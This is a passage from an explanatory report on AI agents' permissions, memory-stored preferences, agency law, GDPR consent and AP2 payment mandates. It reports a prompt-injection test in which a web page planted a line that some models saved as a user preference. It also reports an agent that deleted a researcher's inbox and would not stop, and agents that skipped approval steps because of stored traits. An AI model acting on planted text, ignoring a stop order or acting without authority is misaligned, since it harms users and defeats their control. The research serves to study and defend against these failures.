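A stored approval can outlast the situation in which the user gave it, so it should have an expiry date and the user should be able to revoke it. But ConLeash can't express "allow for today", and Li and colleagues point out that the Model Context Protocol defines no way to revoke a permission.

*Delegation Rights* (2026), a legal and economic argument for letting people use AI agents on their own accounts, says that a user should be able to end an agent's authority without closing the account. Revocation should also cancel the credentials the agent is using and stop any actions it has already queued. For example, if an assistant queues a lunch order at 11:00 for delivery at 12:30, and the user withdraws her permission at 11:15, deleting the standing rule won't cancel the queued order. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a queued message whose approval the user has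 withdrawn. They argue that a system has to check permission again as its work proceeds, because a check on the first call can't cover everything that follows from it.

Overlapping permissions can also mislead users. Suppose a user lets an agent read her calendar for October and later gives it access to the whole year. In *AC4A*, both permissions can exist at once, and if she removes the one for October, the agent can still read October under the other. She has to notice this herself. A better screen would show her what the agent can still do whenever she removes a permission.

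Some designs grant standing permission without involving the user. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes default standing permissions for routine tasks that do little harm and are easy to reverse. An agent would qualify through attributes that others can verify, such as a safety certificate or a reputation score above some threshold. The system would keep checking these attributes and automatically revoke the permission if they lapsed. This is a reasonable way for a company to decide which agents can access its data, but the attributes only describe the agent. A lunch assistant with an excellent reputation will probably order the right food, but its reputation is not evidence that the user has asked it to order.

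### Rules in the conversation and rules in the software

A lunch rule with a price limit and an end date is the kind of scope that the assistant and user should agree on under OpenAI's *Model Spec*. But a user may not be able to set such a rule in a product. When Michael and Roesner tried five agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June 2026, ChatGPT's chat mode required the user's approval for every action that had a permission setting, and they found no way to grant standing permission instead. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they couldn't set any permissions for the browser, so a user could limit what the agent did there only by telling the model in words. Unlike most research systems, the products generally let users change their settings later. All of these agents change often, so these details may be out of date.

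Telling the model in words can be enough to grant permission, but it is less reliable for setting a limit. Yan recalls a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent then began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was explicit, but only the agent's own interpretation enforced it. If the lunch user types "no more than $15" into a chat, something other than the model has to check the price to ensure a $20 order can't go through. This is part of the idea behind signed payment mandates.

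## Stored preferences in assistants with memory

A user who types a limit into a chat relies on the model to interpret it correctly. An assistant with memory adds another risk, because it may store a shorter version of what she said and act on that weeks later.

Suppose a user tells her assistant that she prefers evening showings when she goes to the cinema with friends, and it saves the note "prefers evening showings". A month later, she asks it to get tickets for herself and her seven-year-old, and it books the 9 p.m. showing. The assistant had better evidence than repeated choices would have given it, because she had stated her preference. But that preference was about going with friends, and she had never said the assistant could choose the time.

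### How a remark becomes a note

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a memory usually works. A language model extracts facts and preferences from past conversations, and the system stores them as notes. When the user makes a new request, the system retrieves the notes that seem related and puts them in the model's prompt with the request. The model then answers or takes an action.

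To find related notes, most systems convert the request and each note into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compare the two lists. If q is the embedding of the request and m that of a note, their similarity is

cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖).

The notes with the highest scores go into the prompt. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Similarity* that a note can score highly against a request and still be the wrong one to use. For example, a note about evening showings will score highly against a request for cinema tickets, whoever is coming. If the note still contained "with friends", the system would probably retrieve it for the family outing too, but the model could then recognise that it didn't apply.

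A model can drop the condition as soon as it writes the note. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) had five models write notes after a chat about something like organising a garage, in which the user mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. Four models recorded this in at least 99% of cases and the fifth in 78%, often as a general trait, such as "gets anxious easily". In another test, the user asked for a two-line summary of one news article, and in 45% of cases GLM-5.3 Flash saved this as a preference for brevity in every later answer. The experiment made the models write notes after every session, though, and a commercial assistant may be more selective.

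A designer could require more evidence before storing a lasting preference than before storing a short-term interest. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this in *PersonaMem-v3* when they built simulated users from social-media activity. Each explicit sign of a preference, such as a like, counted as one point, and each implicit sign, such as lingering over a post, counted as half a point. A lasting preference needed 20 points if the evidence was explicit and 50 if it was implicit, while a short-term interest needed only three. By this count, ten noodle lunches would show a short-term interest in noodles but not a lasting preference. The researchers chose the thresholds to suit their own data, so the exact numbers are of little use for lunch orders. Separating short-term interests from lasting preferences is still useful, because someone planning a trip may want hotel suggestions this month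 and never again.

### Preferences in the wrong context

*Over-personalisation* is the use of personal information where it doesn't help or doesn't belong. Jiang and colleagues list four forms: mentioning an interest so often that the user tires of it, making inappropriate or sensitive inferences, adding personal details to a request that doesn't need them, and agreeing with the user too readily. They found that adding a memory module increased over-personalisation in some models and reduced it in others. The late cinema booking is harder to catch than most of these because a preference about showtimes is clearly relevant to buying tickets, even when the condition for applying it isn't met.

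In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well assistants apply preferences only in the right context. Their benchmark, MemPABench, covers preferences about how the assistant behaves, such as whether it asks before acting or contacts the user unprompted. These preferences are closer to permission than a taste in films is. The researchers based four simulated users on characters from two television comedies and changed the names so that models couldn't recognise them. Each user had 14 preferences at work and 14 in personal life, and about a third differed between the two. Over 99 sessions, the users revealed their preferences by reacting to what the assistant did.

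The table shows how often the assistants then chose the right behaviour, averaged over four language models. Choosing at random would have been right 45.2% of the time.

| | No memory | Notes in a file the model reads in full | Three systems that retrieve notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right overall | 49.6% | 59.2% | 49.9–50.0% |
| Right both at work and in personal life, where the two differ | 21.8% | 14.4% | 19.9–22.2% |
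| Right both before and after a preference changed | 11.2% | 25.4% | 10.8–15.0% |

The file helped the assistants learn users' preferences, but not whether those preferences applied at work, in personal use, or both. In 26.9% of the cases where a user's work and personal preferences differed, the assistant applied one of them in both settings. In a personal session, one user asked the assistant to handle one task at a time. The assistant saved this as a general rule and recorded a later correction at work only as a narrow exception. In tests on a work task where the user wanted something else, three of the four models still handled one task at a time on every attempt.

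The retrieval systems had a different problem. They mostly retrieved what had happened in earlier sessions and left out how the user had felt about it. In one case, a user had objected to an unrequested reminder from the assistant. All three systems had stored the objection, but none retrieved it. One retrieved the reminder instead, so the assistant could see that it had sent a reminder unprompted but not that the user had complained. With all three systems, the assistant wrongly chose to contact the user often.

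When Li and colleagues told the models which behaviour the user wanted in the current context, the models chose correctly in both contexts 99.5% of the time. The models can therefore follow such a preference if the memory system has already determined that it applies. This doesn't show that they would apply a conditional note correctly, because the researchers had already determined which behaviour the context called for.

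The MemSyco-Bench results suggest that models can overlook the conditions on a preference even when they have the full conversation, so losing those conditions from a note is only part of the problem. In one group of tests, a past preference did not apply to the current task, such as a liking for concise writing when the user needed a detailed team report. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrongly followed the old preference in 17% of cases with the full conversation and in 15% to 22% with seven different memory systems. The smaller Qwen3-8B did so in 25% of cases with the full conversation and in 23% to 57% with a memory system.

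An assistant can also mistake an old preference for a current one. When a preference had changed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the outdated version in 16% of cases if it had the whole conversation, and in 22% to 49% with the memory systems. Retrieving both versions wasn't enough to fix this. One system, A-Mem, gave Qwen3-8B both the old and the new preference in almost 99% of the tests, but the model answered only 24% of those correctly. If the cinema user says in June that she now prefers matinees, her assistant may retrieve both notes and still book an evening showing.

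### Choosing for the user

A stored preference can affect unrelated decisions. Cahyono tested five models on 100 everyday questions, 20 of which depended on the user's priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. Two other models judged whether each answer picked an option without explaining the trade-off. When memory contained only neutral facts about the user, the five models did this in 0% to 3% of answers.

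The experiment then added a preference in one of two ways. In the first, memory contained the ordinary note "Prefers short, simple answers". In the second, the user asked the model to summarise a web page that contained a line addressed to AI assistants. Some models saved the planted line as the user's preference for very short answers with no warnings, which the user had never expressed.

| Model | Chose for the user with the ordinary note | Chose for the user after the planted line |
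|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 38% | 80% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 10% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3% | 0% |

The high figures in the last column come from an attack, so they are weak evidence about a user whose assistant remembers only what she told it. They also depend on the wording of the planted line. When a web page planted a plain preference for short, simple answers, Gemini and DeepSeek left out important information about as often as when the user had stated that preference. The clause against warnings accounted for the rest. That comparison measured missing information, so it may not apply exactly to choices. Assistants can avoid this failure, since Claude Haiku 5.5 never saved the planted line and GPT-6 Luna never saved the part about warnings.

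The ordinary note is more relevant to permission. A user who likes short answers hasn't said which insurance she wants or that she wants the assistant to choose. Yet when a parent was deciding between the train and a flight to Edinburgh, Gemini, given that note, told the parent to take the train. A short answer can still leave the decision to the user, for example by saying that the train is easier with children and the flight is quicker, if that is the trade-off.

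Still, the assistant only gave advice in these tests. A user who got a one-sided answer could ask about the alternative if she realised there was one.

### From a stored trait to an action

When an agent acts through other software, it sends a tool call, an instruction with settings such as a file name or a price limit. Zhang and colleagues used a benchmark of 105 tasks to test whether stored notes about a user change these settings. The notes described everyday traits, such as impatience or a preference for minimal effort. The tasks involved settings that protect the user's work, including whether to check a change first, allow it to be undone, keep a log, or wait for someone's approval.

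A judge model counted a failure when the settings moved too far from what the task required. Failures rose for all six models with each of the four memory systems tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 22.9% of tasks without memory and in 77.1% to 91.4% with it. GPT-5.1, the least affected of the newer models, went from 28.6% to between 37.1% and 48.6%. Newer versions may do better, and the benchmark was designed to provoke these errors, so the rates don't show how often they happen in ordinary use. But an agent that skips an approval step because its user is impatient is treating a remark about her character as permission to act without her approval.

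To reduce such errors, the researchers built a small filter called MemGate that sits between the stored notes and the model. For each request and note, it computes weights between 0 and 1 that reduce the influence of the parts of the note's embedding that don't suit the request. The system then ranks the notes again. The researchers trained MemGate on 1,640 artificial examples, each pairing a suitable memory with an unsuitable one.

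With the filter, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 25.7% to 28.6% of tasks, close to its rate without memory. GPT-4o-mini improved much less when it used the personal agent OpenClaw. Its failure rate fell from 62.9% to 54.3%, compared with 48.6% without memory. MemGate also preserved or slightly improved most measures of useful recall, so it did more than hide notes from the model.

A filter like this would probably help when a note about impatience turns up in a task about deleting files. It can help less with "prefers evening showings", which looks suitable for a cinema request. If the note no longer includes "with friends", the filter has no information showing that the preference might not apply to the family outing.

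### Act, suggest or ask

An assistant can limit the damage from an inaccurate stored preference by using preferences only to shape its suggestions, and acting only when the user has clearly asked it to. If neither an instruction nor a preference settles the choice, the assistant can ask.

*MAESTRO* (Lee, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a cinema-ticket assistant that broadly works this way. If the user says "March 11th", she is telling the assistant to pick that date. If she has said she would like a shorter film, it sorts the films by length, highlights the shortest and asks whether she wants it. If she hasn't said which cinemas she likes, it asks.

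MAESTRO also doesn't store a preference merely because the user selected something, so choosing ten evening tickets wouldn't create one. When the user states a preference, MAESTRO records it as either firm or weak, and treats unclear cases as weak. A firm preference hides the options that don't meet it, though the user can bring them back with a "Show All" button. A weak preference only reorders or highlights options.

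With this design, the note about evening showings would do little harm. The assistant might highlight the 9 p.m. showing, and the user would see it and choose the matinee. The note could still do harm if the assistant recorded the preference as a firm requirement and left the matinees off the list, because she might not notice they were missing.

The researchers tested MAESTRO with 33 students, who booked tickets to meet assigned requirements. With MAESTRO, the students' final bookings left fewer firm requirements unmet than with an ordinary chat assistant, though the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). They also made fewer selections along the way that broke a requirement. They were not significantly more likely to get the whole booking right, and the time they took did not differ significantly. Twenty-six of the 33 ranked a version of MAESTRO first.

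The study tested MAESTRO's suggestions together with its different screen layout and its help for users who needed to go back from a dead end, so these results don't measure the separate effect of suggesting instead of acting. After seeing the results, Lee and colleagues recommended that assistants confirm with the user before committing them to anything and act alone only on steps that are easy to undo, but they didn't test this proposal separately.

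### Keeping preferences in their place

Another safeguard is to have the model analyze the request before it uses the user's profile. In the two-stage method that Cahyono tested, the model first lists up to three things the user needs to know, based on her question and the relevant facts but not her preferences. It then writes a simplified answer that must include everything on that list.

The test used notes describing the user as anxious and fond of short answers, and the user also asked the model to keep it simple. Under those conditions, the method reduced how often DeepSeek V4 Pro chose for the user from 60% to 15%, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 35% to 5%, and Claude Haiku 5.5 from 40% to 0%. All five models also left out less information with the method, though still more than they did with neutral memory. The method requires one extra call to the model.

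For the cinema request, the assistant could first work out that a seven-year-old is coming and that the user hasn't said what time she wants. It would look up the user's preferences only after that, and would then weigh the note about evenings against the child's age, an obvious reason for going earlier. But the experiment tested answers, and the method might work less well for bookings.

Telling a model to be careful has been less successful. A one-line instruction in Cahyono's study got the models to admit when they had left something out, but they still left out much of it. Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate. This helped when a memory conflicted with evidence, but it lowered the model's accuracy by 13 to 21 points on tasks where it should have used the memory. Asking the model "Are you sure?" lowered average accuracy by 10 to 28 points, depending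 on the memory system. The model had no new information to help it reconsider, and the user, who could have supplied some, wasn't asked.

A more direct fix is to store the condition with the preference. The cinema note would record that she likes evening showings, that she said this about going out with friends, and when she said it. Keeping her original words too would let the assistant check its summary. If the assistant didn't know who was coming, it would have a reason to ask. If she was going with her child, it should conclude that the note doesn't apply, without inferring that she dislikes evening showings with her child.

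MAESTRO stores part of such a record by listing, with each preference, the booking steps it affects. The assistant can use this list to see that a preference is relevant when choosing a time, but not whether it holds for this outing. Cahyono proposes storing the source of each preference, letting users see their notes, and refusing to save preferences that come from web pages or other content. These measures seem sensible, especially against planted notes, but the study didn't test them. Storing a condition also wouldn't guarantee that the model follows it, as the mistakes with full conversations in MemSyco-Bench show.

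Whatever the record contains, it only describes what she likes. Permission to book belongs in a separate entry, like the standing rules that users write or confirm.

### Being asked again

A user who has explained her preferences once has good reason to be annoyed if the assistant keeps asking about them. Li and colleagues, who built MemPABench, argue that repeated questions and unnecessary confirmations are a burden even when the assistant completes every task correctly. They tested with simulated users, so they didn't measure how annoying real people find this. The MAESTRO study offers some evidence from real participants, who liked that MAESTRO remembered their preferences when they had to go back a step. One hoped to write down all their preferences at once and get a list of suitable options, and several wanted the assistant to look ahead to later steps. But MAESTRO's extra messages made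 it feel more burdensome when people used it by voice and had to wait for it to finish speaking.

This is a strong reason to remember preferences, but a weaker reason to act on them without asking. When the user says she is going out with friends again, the assistant should list evening showings first, without making her explain why she prefers them, and let her choose.

The assistant can also ask fewer questions by choosing ones whose answers it will use many times. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, give an example in which asking about a preference costs the user 0.15, in effort and lost privacy, and knowing it improves each relevant task by 0.05. An assistant that considers only the current task will never ask, because the question always appears to lose 0.10. But if it uses the answer four times, the user gains 0.20 for a cost of 0.15. In general,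 the question is worth asking when

expected number of uses × gain per use > cost of asking.

The researchers tested this idea on simulated users with sequences of tasks such as booking travel and restaurants. Over 20 tasks, about a third of the missing preferences that were worth learning and feasible to ask about were valuable only because the assistant could reuse them. An assistant that considered one task at a time learned 5.1% of these, while one that also considered future tasks learned 80.3%. But asking about every unknown preference left users worse off than asking nothing, so the benefit came from choosing questions carefully.

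The simulated users had fixed preferences that they could report when asked, but a real user may not have formed hers yet. This calculation, like the off-switch one, leaves out whether she wants to decide for herself. Still, it suggests that a good time to settle the condition on the cinema note is when she first says she prefers evening showings. The assistant can then ask, "Always, or just with friends?" By the example's numbers, asking becomes worthwhile on the fourth use. If the assistant can buy tickets, though, the loss from a wrong note may be far more than 0.05 each time, and asking could be worthwhile on the first booking.

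## Authority from conduct in law and in agent payments

An office manager reorders paper from the same supplier whenever stock runs low. The owner never told him he could, but she sees and pays every invoice without objecting. After a year of this, he can reasonably place the next order without asking, and a US court would probably agree. If repeated conduct can create permission between people, a critic can fairly ask why ten Friday noodle orders shouldn't give an assistant permission to place the next one.

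US judges often consult the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that is not binding in itself. In agency law, an *agent* is a person who acts for another, the *principal*. Under the *Restatement*'s definition, the principal must show that she agrees to the agent acting on her behalf and under her control, and the agent must also agree.

An agent has *actual authority* for an act if, when he acts, he reasonably believes that the principal wants him to do it, and that belief accords with what she has conveyed to him by words or conduct. The agent's belief resembles the prediction that the lunch user would be glad to find her lunch ordered, but a prediction alone doesn't meet the requirement that the principal convey her wishes. If the office manager learned from a survey that most owners like their managers to buy paper, he might be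 right about his own employer, but she would have conveyed nothing to him.

An instruction also gives authority for the smaller steps it requires. Open Casebook, a legal textbook, gives the example of a mechanic told to repair a car's brakes. He can presumably choose his own tools, and perhaps order parts, but he can't open a laboratory to develop new brakes. Similarly, "order my noodles" covers paying the usual delivery fee but not buying next Friday's lunch.

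### When earlier acts create authority

The previous edition of the Restatement had a rule that closely fits the office manager's case. If a principal acquiesces in a series of acts by her agent, this indicates that he is authorized to do similar things in future. The Kentucky Court of Appeals decided a case of this kind in 1990, *Mill Street Church of Christ v. Hogan*. A church had hired Bill Hogan to paint its building. It had let him bring in his brother on earlier jobs, and he did so again without asking. The brother fell from a ladder and broke his arm. The court held that Hogan had authority to hire his brother, partly because the church had allowed it before and partly because Hogan needed help with the work.

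In cases like these, the inference is reasonable because the principal knew what the agent had done on his own initiative, could have objected, and could have stopped him at any time. If the owner never saw the invoices, the manager could infer nothing from her silence. If she had no practical way to object, her silence might only mean that she had given up. A wrong inference does less harm when the principal can correct it, and she can end the agent's actual authority by telling him, even if she had promised not to revoke it.

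The ten lunch orders don't meet these conditions. The owner acquiesced in orders her manager had started, but the lunch user started all ten orders herself, so she had nothing to acquiesce in.

Suppose the assistant orders the eleventh lunch anyway and sends a message: "I ordered your usual without waiting for you. Reply STOP and I won't do it again." She reads it, eats the noodles and doesn't reply, and the same happens on the next two Fridays. She now knows that the assistant acts first, and she has had three easy chances to stop it. A person in the assistant's position could reasonably begin to believe that she wants the next lunch too, though no rule fixes how many lunches that takes. The belief would extend to similar orders, such as the same noodles at about the same price, but not to dinner for her team.

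The assistant would gain this authority from orders it had no authority to place, which is troubling. A human agent who tries this takes a risk, because he has a duty to stay within his actual authority and may have to compensate the principal for the loss. A company could have its assistant place such orders for a million users at once, expect most of them to say nothing, and apologise to the rest. It could learn the same thing without overreach by asking each user before the eleventh lunch.

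These rules also apply to the assistant only by analogy. Under the 2006 Restatement's commentary, a computer program is an instrument of the people who use it and can't be an agent in the legal sense. A court might treat the company that runs the assistant as the user's agent, depending on what the company and the user had agreed.

### Approving an order afterwards

A principal can also approve an unauthorised act after it has happened. According to the American Law Institute, this *ratification* gives the act the same effect as if the agent had acted with actual authority. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement as its Reporter, calls the doctrine useful in practice but "somewhat ragged" in theory in *Ratification*.

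If the user finds the eleventh lunch on her desk and writes "Thanks, but ask me next time", she ratifies that purchase but refuses standing permission. If she eats it without comment, her conduct may ratify the order, provided she knows what happened. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" to approve, made with full knowledge of the relevant events. A user who thinks a colleague bought the noodles doesn't ratify the assistant's order by eating them.

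*Apparent authority* exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone may act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did (Open Casebook, *Apparent Authority*, 2024). The restaurant has received ten orders through the user's assistant, and she paid for them all. When an eleventh arrives the same way, the restaurant has good reason to think it comes from her.

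| | What it depends on | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Actual authority | The agent's reasonable belief, based on what the principal conveyed to him | Whether he was allowed to act |
| Apparent authority | A third party's reasonable belief, traceable to the principal | Whether she is bound to the third party |
| Ratification | The principal's approval afterwards, with knowledge of the facts | Whether she is bound by an act she hadn't authorised |

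The ten orders could therefore oblige her to pay the restaurant for the eleventh lunch, although they gave the assistant no authority to order it. A company that points to the completed payment as proof of permission confuses the restaurant's position with its own. The restaurant cooked the food in good faith and couldn't see whether she had asked for it, but the assistant had received no request from her.

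### Silence from a user who may not have noticed

A user is more likely to notice an unrequested lunch on her desk than a $4 delivery subscription on her card statement. Suppose that when she notices an unrequested order she minds, she objects 80% of the time. If she notices 90% of the orders, she stays silent about 28% of those she minds and all of those she doesn't. If it is initially equally likely that she minds or doesn't, three independent silent Fridays raise the probability that she doesn't mind to about 98%. If she notices only 20% of the orders, the same three Fridays raise it to about 63%.

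The weeks may not be independent, because someone who has muted the assistant's messages will miss every message. In that case, further silent weeks add very little evidence, as with reflexive approvals in coding agents.

However high the probability, her silence supports a claim of authority only if she knew about the orders.

### Consent in EU data protection law

In *Planet49* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a user did not validly consent to cookies by leaving a pre-ticked box ticked. The box was on the entry page of a German company's online lottery, and entrants had to untick it to refuse cookies that would track their online behaviour for advertising. The court reasoned that nobody could objectively establish whether a user who left the tick in place had agreed, because she might not have read the text beside the box or even noticed the box.

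The case concerned cookies, but the cookie rules take their definition of consent from data protection law. Article 4(11) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under Recital 32 in the preamble, silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity do not count as consent. Under Article 7(3), a person may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it.

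The lunch user's silence on three Fridays would therefore not count as consent under the GDPR, even if she had read every message. Recital 32 does allow a person to consent through conduct, by choosing a technical setting or by other behaviour that clearly shows agreement. The GDPR differs from agency law mainly on whether a person's failure to act can show agreement.

German law also recognises authority by toleration (*Duldungsvollmacht*), so this isn't simply a difference between Europe and America. Under that doctrine, someone who knowingly lets another person act as her representative can be bound by what that person agrees with others. Agency law decides who is bound by a transaction, often after an outsider has delivered goods and expects payment, while the GDPR decides whether an organisation may process personal data. If silence never counted as authority in agency law, a principal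 could accept a year of paper deliveries and then refuse to pay the invoices. Under the GDPR, the organisation that wants consent also designs the screen, so if silence counted as consent, it could get consent from millions of strangers through a box they overlook. Unwanted data processing is also harder to undo than an unwanted purchase, which can be refunded, because nothing can make an advertiser forget what it has learned.

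The GDPR governs the processing of personal data, not whether an assistant may buy a user's lunch. Consent is only one of its six lawful bases for processing, so a company might keep a user's order history without her consent because it needs it to provide the service she signed up for. Authority to order her lunch doesn't allow the company to sell that history to an advertiser.

Still, an assistant's maker is more like the lottery company than the office manager, because it writes the notifications, sets the defaults and may earn more when users stay silent. A designer has good reason to follow the GDPR's rule that silence isn't consent when seeking standing permission to spend money, even where the law doesn't require it. A user who wants her lunches handled would have to tap once to agree, and users who never saw the message would be protected.

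### Signed permission for purchases

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 for purchases made by AI agents. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action" among its principles. The user must approve limits in advance for a purchase made while she is away, as with the instruction "buy these shoes when the price drops below $100".

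The record of that approval is a *mandate*, a signed digital document that shows if anyone has altered it. A *checkout mandate* covers what the agent may buy, and a *payment mandate* covers how it may pay. Each can be *open*, meaning that it sets limits for a purchase nobody has chosen yet, or *closed*, meaning that it approves one particular basket or payment. For the Friday lunch, the process in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* would go roughly as follows:

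1. The assistant drafts open mandates from what the user has asked for.
2. A *trusted surface*, a screen that no language model controls, shows her the limits. She approves them, for example with her fingerprint.
3. The trusted surface signs the mandates with her key or, in another version, with the key of the company that provides the assistant. The mandates name the assistant's own key, so that no other program can use them.
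4. On Friday, the assistant fills a basket, and signs closed mandates for that basket and its exact price.
5. The restaurant checks the basket against her limits. The source of her payment details, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment. Both checks must run in ordinary code, and the restaurant and its payment processor return signed receipts.

A mandate could carry these limits, most of which come from AP2's *Payment Mandate*:

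| Limit | What it restricts | Possible setting for the lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed merchants and payees | Who may sell and receive the money | The noodle restaurant |
| Line items | Products and quantities | One bowl of her usual noodles |
| Amount range | Each payment | At most $15 |
| Budget | All payments together | $150 |
| Recurrence | How often, and how many times | Weekly, at most 12 times |
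| Execution date | First and last dates | 9 October to 31 December |
| Allowed payment instruments | Which card or account | Her debit card |

If every lunch cost $15, the budget would stop the assistant after the tenth order. A $20 order would fail no matter how the model interpreted her instructions. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably stop malicious text from manipulating a language model, so they treat every model as a possible attacker and rely on the limits to contain the damage.

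A mandate still doesn't cover all of the lunch rule. It can limit the price, which the bounded tool permissions described earlier can't, but its "weekly" setting doesn't specify Fridays. Developers can define new limits, so someone could add one for the day of the week. Recurrence also seems to be an exception to a general rule that an agent may not present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected.

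The strength of the evidence depends partly on who signed. A signature from the user's own key shows that someone with access to it approved these limits. If the assistant's provider signs instead, the restaurant has to trust that the provider showed her the limits and got her consent. Either way, a signature doesn't show that she read them. The assistant drafts the mandate, so a careless draft might allow $150 per lunch, and she might approve it as quickly as users approve a coding agent's prompts. If the restaurant doubts whether it can supply what she wants, it can require her to come back and confirm.

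Ending a mandate is harder than ending a human agent's authority. The specification recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, and the mandates in its published examples last one hour. The lunch mandate would last nearly three months. The documentation recommends that agents let users manage active mandates and notify them of purchases, including those made in their absence. But if the signing screen belongs to a separate wallet or app, the specification does not cover managing mandates there. A user who tells her assistant to stop would have to rely on it to stop presenting the signed document, unless the wallet or the restaurant could also learn that she had changed her mind.

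In a dispute, the mandates and receipts would give a court much better evidence of actual authority than ten past orders would. They would also give the restaurant a sounder basis for believing that the assistant may buy. AP2's designers say that the protocol should supply evidence for disputes, but they leave it to payment networks and others to decide who bears a loss.

AP2 is still a draft. PayPal described an earlier version with three kinds of mandate (cart, intent and payment). Version 0.2 replaced these with two kinds, each of which can be open or closed. The documents also contain inconsistencies, such as an example that sets the limit on each payment at 100.50 when it should be a whole number of cents. Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, where two working groups are continuing to standardise it. Biometric Update's *Anthropic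 pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve* reports that EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for card payments, has published its own framework for agent payments and invited comments until 30 September. Shops and banks may therefore end up using something different from version 0.2.

### Agents that run in the background

*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent may run in the background only if the user has affirmatively chosen it. When she starts a task herself, she needs no separate setting, because asking for the task already expresses her choice.

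This choice lets the agent run, but a separate rule covers which decisions it may make alone. The user can sort those decisions by how sensitive the data is, how much is at stake, or whether she can undo the result. By default, the agent may not start a task for her. If it needs a decision while she is away, it must refer the decision to her or decline. She can also let an agent stay available but forbid it to start anything unasked, or let it act within its original job but not take on new ones.

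Kochar and colleagues built eight prototypes to test parts of their proposal. In one, a travel agent could take six actions, including buying a non-refundable ticket, sending passport details to an airline and signing the user up for a newsletter. When the platform's defaults counted as her consent, four of the six ran without her approval. With the proposed controls, the agent had to ask about every action she hadn't explicitly allowed, and it didn't take the action if she was unavailable. In another prototype, a productivity assistant gained an email sender and a behaviour tracker six months after the user had signed up. Both stayed off until she approved them, because the program compared each new tool with a record of what she had accepted at sign-up.

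The prototypes show that developers can build these controls, but not that people would use them well. Kochar and colleagues leave user studies to future work and warn that too many choices could repeat the problem of the web's cookie banners. They also audited the documentation of 30 AI products and found that it gave the default behavior for only 40% of the settings and actions it described. A user who leaves a setting unchanged may not know what is switched on if the default isn't documented, so her inaction is poor evidence of agreement. Enforcement is harder when an agent runs on a company's servers and completes a purchase overnight, because the user has to trust the company's account of what the agent did.

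Under the proposal, the lunch user could let her assistant run in the background and prepare her order without letting it buy anything. If she had signed a mandate the week before for Friday lunches, it could order within the mandate's limits even while she was in a meeting.
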